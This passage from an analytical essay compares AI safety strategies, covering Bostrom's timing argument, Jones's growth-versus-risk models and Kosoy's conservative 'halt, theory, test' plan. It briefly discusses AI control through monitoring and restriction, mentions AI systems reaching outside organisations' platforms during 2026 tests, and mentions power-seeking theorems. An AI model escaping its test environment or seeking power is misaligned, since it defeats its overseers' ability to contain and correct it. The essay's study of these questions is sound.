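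Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarised Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument that "we should go for it". Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, counts the paper as a case for accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances, though at 58 he has more to gain from speed than most people by Bostrom's reasoning. Bostrom writes that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. A reply in the paper's online discussion defends the focus on existing people as one part of a more complicated ethical view, a part worth studying separately before combining it with the others.

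### Waiting before building, or before using

Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving quickly until they can build superintelligence and then pausing briefly before they fully deploy it. This nearly reverses the conservative strategy, in which most of the waiting comes before anyone builds a powerful system.

His reason is that researchers should learn much faster once they have the real system to study. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months, 25% over the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which lowers the risk to about 10%. If the system were still five years away, and safety research reduced the risk by 5% a year until then, developers would do best under the model to skip those five years if they could.

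These rates are assumptions, and Kosoy would dispute them because she expects experiments to reveal much less without a theory. If she is right, the burst of progress might be small, and researchers would gain very little by hurrying to reach it.

The model also assumes that a superintelligent system does no harm until its developers launch it. This is hard to accept because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems reached the platforms of outside organisations during tests in 2026. A more capable system could do far more damage before its launch, or someone could steal it. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single moment of launch, but he thinks his conclusions should also hold for a gradual launch.

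The model also fits theoretical research poorly. Bostrom assumes the risk falls steadily, so people can ask each year whether another year's research is worth another year's deaths. With a risk of 20% and a death rate of 0.8%, the research would have to cut the risk by at least 0.64 percentage points that year to justify the delay. A theory that didn't reduce the risk until its twentieth year would fail this test in each of the first 19 years, even if it then cut the risk to 5%. Supporters of the conservative strategy would have to persuade people to commit to the whole wait in advance, and could show them little progress along the way.

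Bostrom's approach is closer to Kosoy's in the version where developers test the system repeatedly and launch only when the results are good enough. Testing improved the expected outcome in all eight of his scenarios. It lengthened the average wait in some and shortened it in others, because systems that kept passing could launch early. The conservative strategy also relies on tests rather than a fixed date, so a single break-even figure understates its value if the tests are reliable.

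### Growth against extinction

Economic growth is a weaker reason to hurry than longer life. In the first model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of ending the world. Because the growth rate is 10 times the risk, people should keep using AI until a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so that multiple starts at about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less.

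The result depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, the ratio reaches 10 only when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If welfare instead levels off towards a maximum, the ratio in Jones's middle case is 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption relative to today's. It then reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%, so people should stop after four and a half years, having run a 4% risk. If the risk of extinction is 2% a year, they should not start in either case.

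In a second model, people face the whole risk once, when they adopt AI. In the middle case, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year, and even unlimited wealth would justify only 7.1%. If AI also halved the death rate, the same growth would justify a risk of up to 29%, because longer lives can be compared directly with lives lost, whereas extra wealth soon stops mattering much.

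The harm from a halt therefore depends mainly on how much longer AI would enable people to live. A halt that let researchers use existing models in medicine would do less harm, though nobody knows how much less.

In his second model, Jones considers whether to use AI at all, not when. He acknowledges that it may be best to delay until safety research can reduce the risk no further. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's work to include pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the original calculation, and in the corrected version a pause is best in some cases. Jones also points out that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. The many people who think the chance of extinction is worse should accept less risk than he calculates.

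### When future generations count

Much longer delays are easy to justify if people who do not yet exist matter as much as those who do. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, imagines people settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It has about 10¹³ stars, and if each supported 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

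Bostrom nevertheless concludes that safety matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years would waste at most about 1% of the time available, while extinction would waste all of it. He therefore argues that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a 20-year halt would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by two millionths of a percentage point.

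*Astronomical Waste* (2003) is consistent with the 2026 paper. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people should put more weight on speed, and the 2026 paper works out how much more.

Even for people who count future generations equally, waiting has a downside if something else might destroy civilization in the meantime. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) compares this background risk with the risk of launching superintelligence. He was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few percent, and he warns that selfish people should be willing to accept more. The break-even formula still works if the yearly chance of extinction from other causes replaces the death rate. If that chance is 0.1% (an invented figure), cutting the AI risk from 20% to 5% justifies a wait of about 170 years, compared with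 21 years when using the death rate.

Jones finds an exception when AI extends life. If AI brings unlimited wealth but does not extend life, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If it also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. But Jones is comparing using AI with never using it. Nearly all of those later generations would still get their longer lives after a temporary halt, so the exception is an argument against a permanent ban, not against waiting.

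For the same reason, people who care about future generations should worry more about a permanent halt than about a long one. Suppose a halt would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 5%, but had a 15% chance of becoming permanent. The chance of eventually getting the benefits would be 0.85 × 0.95, or about 81%, which is hardly better than the 80% chance if development went ahead now.

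## Do lists of AI safety strategies describe it fairly?

Kosoy introduced the conservative strategy in a list of four strategies. Other writers have made their own lists, usually for different purposes. A list can be unfair to a strategy by criticising it more or less than the others, leaving it out, merging it with a plan that only resembles it, or describing it inaccurately.

### Uneven criticism

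In *AI Alignment Metastrategy*, Kosoy writes about a thousand words on the problems with incrementalism. She develops three: capabilities leak, nobody can measure alignment reliably, and progress may jump suddenly. For the first two, she separates flaws in the plan itself from failures by the companies that claim to follow it. She raises two objections to indefinite postponement and three to human enhancement.

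She is much briefer about the plan she prefers. She names one main way it could fail: someone outside the halt builds unaligned transformative AI too early. While discussing incrementalism, she concedes that careless groups could use some theoretical results too. She mentions and answers critics who think the theory is impossible, but only in a footnote.

One commenter asked Kosoy to criticise the conservative strategy in as much detail as the others, even if she or somebody else had already done so in another post. The commenter appealed to a norm of "describing, not persuading" and to the "ideological Turing test", which people pass if they can state an opposing view in a way its supporters would accept as their own. Kosoy does fairly well on that test. Incrementalists would probably recognise their plan in her six steps but reject her claim that companies do not follow it at all. The commenter's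 complaint about uneven criticism is stronger than the appeal to the test.

Her purpose explains much of the imbalance. Incrementalism gets the most criticism because it is her main subject, and she says she discusses the other plans briefly, for contrast. She doesn't argue for the conservative strategy at length either, and instead gives five links to the case for it. But those links don't answer the commenter, who wanted more arguments against the strategy.

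The imbalance would matter less if Kosoy drew no conclusion from the comparison. She does draw one, that a competent civilization would clearly choose the conservative strategy. To support that, she would have to examine all four plans equally hard. Several of her objections to the rivals also apply to her own plan:

| Kosoy's objection | Plan she criticises | Does it apply to the conservative strategy? | Her response |
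|---|---|---|---|
| Careless groups can use what researchers discover | Incrementalist | Partly, because some theorems have direct uses | Concedes it, but thinks theorems are harder to exploit |
| Nobody can tell reliably whether a system is aligned | Incrementalist | Yes, unless the theory provides a way to tell | Implies that a theory would help |
| The plan needs laws that are hard to pass | Incrementalist and human enhancement | Yes, because the halt needs them | Calls for regulation, and expects her plan to fail less badly without it |
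| People lose the value of transformative AI | Indefinite postponement | Yes, for as long as the halt lasts | None |
| It would take too long | Human enhancement, by genetic methods | Possibly | Says that the theory has a long way to go, without an estimate |

The most serious omission is a response about lost value. Kosoy could fairly say that a temporary halt loses less value than a permanent ban, but how much less depends on how long the halt lasts.

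The lack of that estimate also weakens Kosoy's case against genetic enhancement. If the theory took 30 years, people born through embryo selection at the start of the halt would be old enough to help finish the theory. She can reject genetic methods as too slow only if she expects the theory to be finished sooner or the halt to collapse first.

She also never separates the conservative strategy as a plan from the conservative strategy in practice, though she does so for incrementalism. Nobody has halted other AI development, so groups such as CORAL can carry out only the theoretical part of the strategy. When Kosoy criticises companies for lax security and for patching faults without a general solution, she is comparing incrementalism in practice with the conservative strategy as a plan. Her objections to incrementalism as a plan are fairer because they compare one plan with another.

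### Plans that fit none of the four boxes

The same commenter doubted that the classification was helpful at all, because about ten existing programmes did not fit it without losing something important. One was a proposal by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, for an AI system that would work like a pure scientist, forming theories about the world and answering questions with probabilities, but would have no goals of its own and take no actions. Another was cognitive emulation, from the company Conjecture, which aims for systems that reason roughly as people do, in steps that people can follow, so that developers would know what the systems could and could not do.

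Kosoy's distinction between a strategy and a metastrategy answers part of this complaint. Bengio's and Conjecture's proposals are mainly about what kind of system to build. A company that built a slightly more capable AI scientist every year, checking each one, would be following the incrementalist strategy, but a single team could also develop an AI scientist during a halt. The commenter's list also included OpenAI's plan to build an AI system that does alignment research, which is one of Kosoy's examples of a strategy.

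But Kosoy's own plan mixes the two levels. A pure metastrategy would tell people to halt, understand the problem, test cautiously and then build. Kosoy adds that the understanding should come from a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, which is a technical choice. Suppose governments halted all other AI work while Bengio's team spent 20 years developing and cautiously testing an AI scientist, but the team never produced a general theory of agents. On a strict reading of Kosoy's term, this plan would not be conservative, even though it would involve the same halt and caution and might reach the same endpoint.

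The commenter also thought the classification lacked a dimension, because technical, organisational and political strategies can combine in different ways. A group has to decide what to build, who should build it, and what the law should require of everyone else. Three possible answers to each question would give 27 combinations, and Kosoy's list has four. Many of the 27 would make no sense, but at least one that the list omits has been common. For years MIRI followed the conservative strategy without its first step, working on theory with no halt in place.

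However, a list of 27 plans would be much harder to use. Kosoy's short list makes it easy to see that the plans put the same activities in different orders. Two other commenters found the idea of a metastrategy useful, including the critic who thought she had wrongly tied caution to mathematics.

The list also leaves out AI control, which researchers were only beginning to develop when Kosoy wrote. Control researchers try to stop a system from doing harm even if its goals are wrong, by monitoring it and restricting what it can do. Redwood Research has argued that this could work for AI systems of roughly human ability, even if superintelligence would have to be aligned.

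Control changes the weakest part of the incrementalist loop, which is measuring alignment. A developer who relies on control has to check whether the monitors and restrictions would stop the system if it tried to do harm, but doesn't have to detect every unintended motive. The difficulty of measuring alignment would return once systems became too capable to contain, but by then developers might have had years of help from weaker ones. An incrementalist could reasonably complain that Kosoy criticises a version of the plan that leaves out control.

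### The trouble with "Poet"

Kosoy's earlier classification misdescribed Yudkowsky, the best-known person in it. She called him a typical Poet, but in his reply he rejected both the name and the view that problems can be solved on paper.

Kosoy thanked him for the clarification. She crossed out "typical Poet" and replaced it with "sort-of Poet", adding that he differed from her description in an important way.

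Her mistake was understandable because MIRI had spent years working on theory. Another reader asked him whether MIRI's purpose had been to develop theory that would later make safe experiments possible. The reader compared this to the Manhattan Project, where physicists learned enough before testing to avoid blowing themselves up. If so, MIRI's old programme was an early version of the conservative strategy, whatever Yudkowsky now recommends.

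Even after the correction, the critic of the mathematical approach credited Yudkowsky with a plan of "doing better math" in a comment on the later post, although that post names him as the advocate of human enhancement.

Readers of the original review also argued about whether anyone understood how Yudkowsky would approach alignment. One recommended reading the more than one million words he had published. Another asked whether anyone had come to understand his approach by reading them all, and pointed out that even Kosoy, who had been associated with MIRI for years, had apparently misunderstood a major part of it. The first reader suggested Nate Soares, but did not know how much of Soares's understanding came from reading and how much from working with Yudkowsky.

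If someone as close to MIRI as Kosoy could make this mistake, people who classify strategies from a distance will make it too. Showing a draft to the people it describes would catch some of these errors, since Yudkowsky needed only a few sentences to correct Kosoy.

Another participant thought "back off" was a better public message than "back off and augment" because it is easier to understand and does not sound like the start of a science-fiction disaster. This may be good campaign advice, but the shorter slogan leaves out augmentation, which distinguishes Yudkowsky's plan from Kosoy's and from indefinite postponement. Anyone who classified the plans by their supporters' slogans would therefore count all three as one.

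### How other lists divide it up

Governance researchers have a reason to describe the halt and leave out the theory, since governments can order a halt but cannot ensure that anyone proves a theorem. Technical researchers have a reason to do the opposite. If both groups follow their interests, each will describe only half of the conservative strategy.

One comparison of governance strategies fits this expectation well. Its authors reviewed the governance literature, talked to experts and settled on three broad plans:

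- **Cooperative Development.** Governments regulate AI so that trustworthy developers stay ahead. Those developers build aligned systems that protect against unaligned or misused ones.
- **Strategic Advantage.** The United States or a group of allies takes over its AI companies, openly or in effect, and races to build aligned transformative AI before anyone else does.
- **Global Moratorium.** Governments slow or stop the development of AI above some level of capability, to gain time for technical alignment, governance or defensive measures.

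The conservative strategy starts like the moratorium and ends like Cooperative Development. Kosoy's "AI defense system" could easily be the group of protective systems described under Cooperative Development. But the definition of the moratorium does not require a theory or any particular order of research and testing. It mentions technical alignment only as one possible use of the time gained.

The authors recommend different plans depending on how hard alignment is and how soon transformative AI will arrive. If alignment were very hard and transformative AI were eight years away, they would favour a moratorium. If the moratorium held and pushed transformative AI back to 30 years away, they would favour Cooperative Development, which they prefer on long enough timelines however hard alignment is. Following both recommendations in turn would be close to the conservative strategy. The authors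 allow for such a change of plan and note that some moratorium proposals already include one, but they warn that faster chips might accumulate in the meantime.

The list leaves room for the conservative strategy but doesn't name it. Its format makes the strategy easy to miss because the list mostly treats the arrival date as a fact to which people should adapt, whereas a halt is meant to change that date.

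Their scale of alignment difficulty also leaves out the theory, though less obviously. At the "impossible" end, any system trained by deep learning becomes misaligned and seeks power once it is superhuman, whatever its developers do. Kosoy could accept that and still think alignment was possible with another design. If deep learning could not be made safe, that would be her strongest reason to look for a theory, but the scale ends there without considering other designs.

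The authors also make one wrong claim about the conservative strategy. They object that a moratorium gives up a potentially very beneficial technology. That is true of a permanent ban, but they define a moratorium as a way to gain time before going further, and a temporary halt only postpones the benefits. Their criteria for a good outcome include avoiding extinction and leaving room for moral progress, but not reaching that outcome early. By those criteria, a halt that ended safely would lose very little.

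In other respects they are fair to people who want a halt. They name some supporters, including MIRI, and accept that under certain assumptions a moratorium is the most rational choice. They also cite partial successes in restricting nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, though they warn that AI differs from these in important ways. They consider a moratorium the hardest of the three strategies to achieve, and thought governments were already closest to Cooperative Development. Amodei's 2026 proposals for regulation belong in that category too.

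The comparison also shows that Kosoy's list has no entry for a national project. Such a project would use incrementalist methods, but it might avoid her criticism that AI companies don't take secrecy as seriously as military and government bodies do, because it could adopt those bodies' rules. It would still have to measure alignment, and a race would leave it less time to do so. The comparison rates Strategic Advantage as the riskiest of the three in itself and predicts that it would be the hardest to abandon, because a race destroys the trust that a moratorium needs. This gives supporters of the conservative strategy a reason to prefer Cooperative Development to a national race if they cannot get a halt yet.

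The evidence about technical lists is less clear. Kosoy's own review fits the expected pattern, because she defined Poets by their forecasts and their attitude to theory, and left out the halt. The label therefore suited Yudkowsky badly, as he was firm about the halt but had given up on the theory.

A draft textbook chapter on AI safety strategies does not fit the pattern. It groups strategies by the harm they address (misuse, misalignment or damage to society as a whole) and mixes technical measures with policy. Its strategies against misuse include keeping dangerous models on their developers' servers, where staff can check who is using them and for what. They also include "defense acceleration", which means developing protective technology faster than attackers can develop threats, for example by using AI to find and repair security flaws in open-source software.

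The chapter's author doubts that AI safety has one simple solution and compares it to climate change, which calls for many measures at once. A reader can combine measures from such a list freely, but the conservative strategy depends on doing things in a fixed order. A list could include both a halt and a theory of agents without showing that the halt is supposed to last until the theory is ready.

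The author also has doubts about the theory. The introduction gives "agent" as an example of a term that may be impossible to define precisely, and step 2 of Kosoy's plan depends on defining it. The introduction also warns that attractive formal arguments can mislead. Alex Turner, who worked on the cautious agents in *Conservative Agency*, was the main author of a theorem about why AI systems might seek power, but now considers it a poor way to think about the problem. These doubts are reasonable, but a reader might take them as background facts about the field, and Kosoy would dispute at least the one about agents.

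The table shows which parts of the conservative strategy appear in Kosoy's own list and in the closest entry in each of the other two classifications.

| Classification and entry | Halt | Theory first | Low-risk tests | Defined endpoint | Advocates' case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Alignment Metastrategy*: conservative | Yes | Yes | Yes | An AI defense system is ready to deploy | Brief, with links |
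| Kosoy's review: Poets | Not in the definition | Yes | No | No | Long, since Kosoy is one |
| Governance comparison: Global Moratorium | Yes | No | No | Only that development may resume later | Partial |

Neither of the other entries mentions low-risk tests, although Kosoy relies on them to catch mistakes in the theory. Leaving them out makes the conservative strategy look like a plan to trust a proof, which is easier to criticize.

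A list could name the halt, the theory, the tests and the endpoint in one sentence and the main doubts about them in another, so lack of space does not excuse these omissions.
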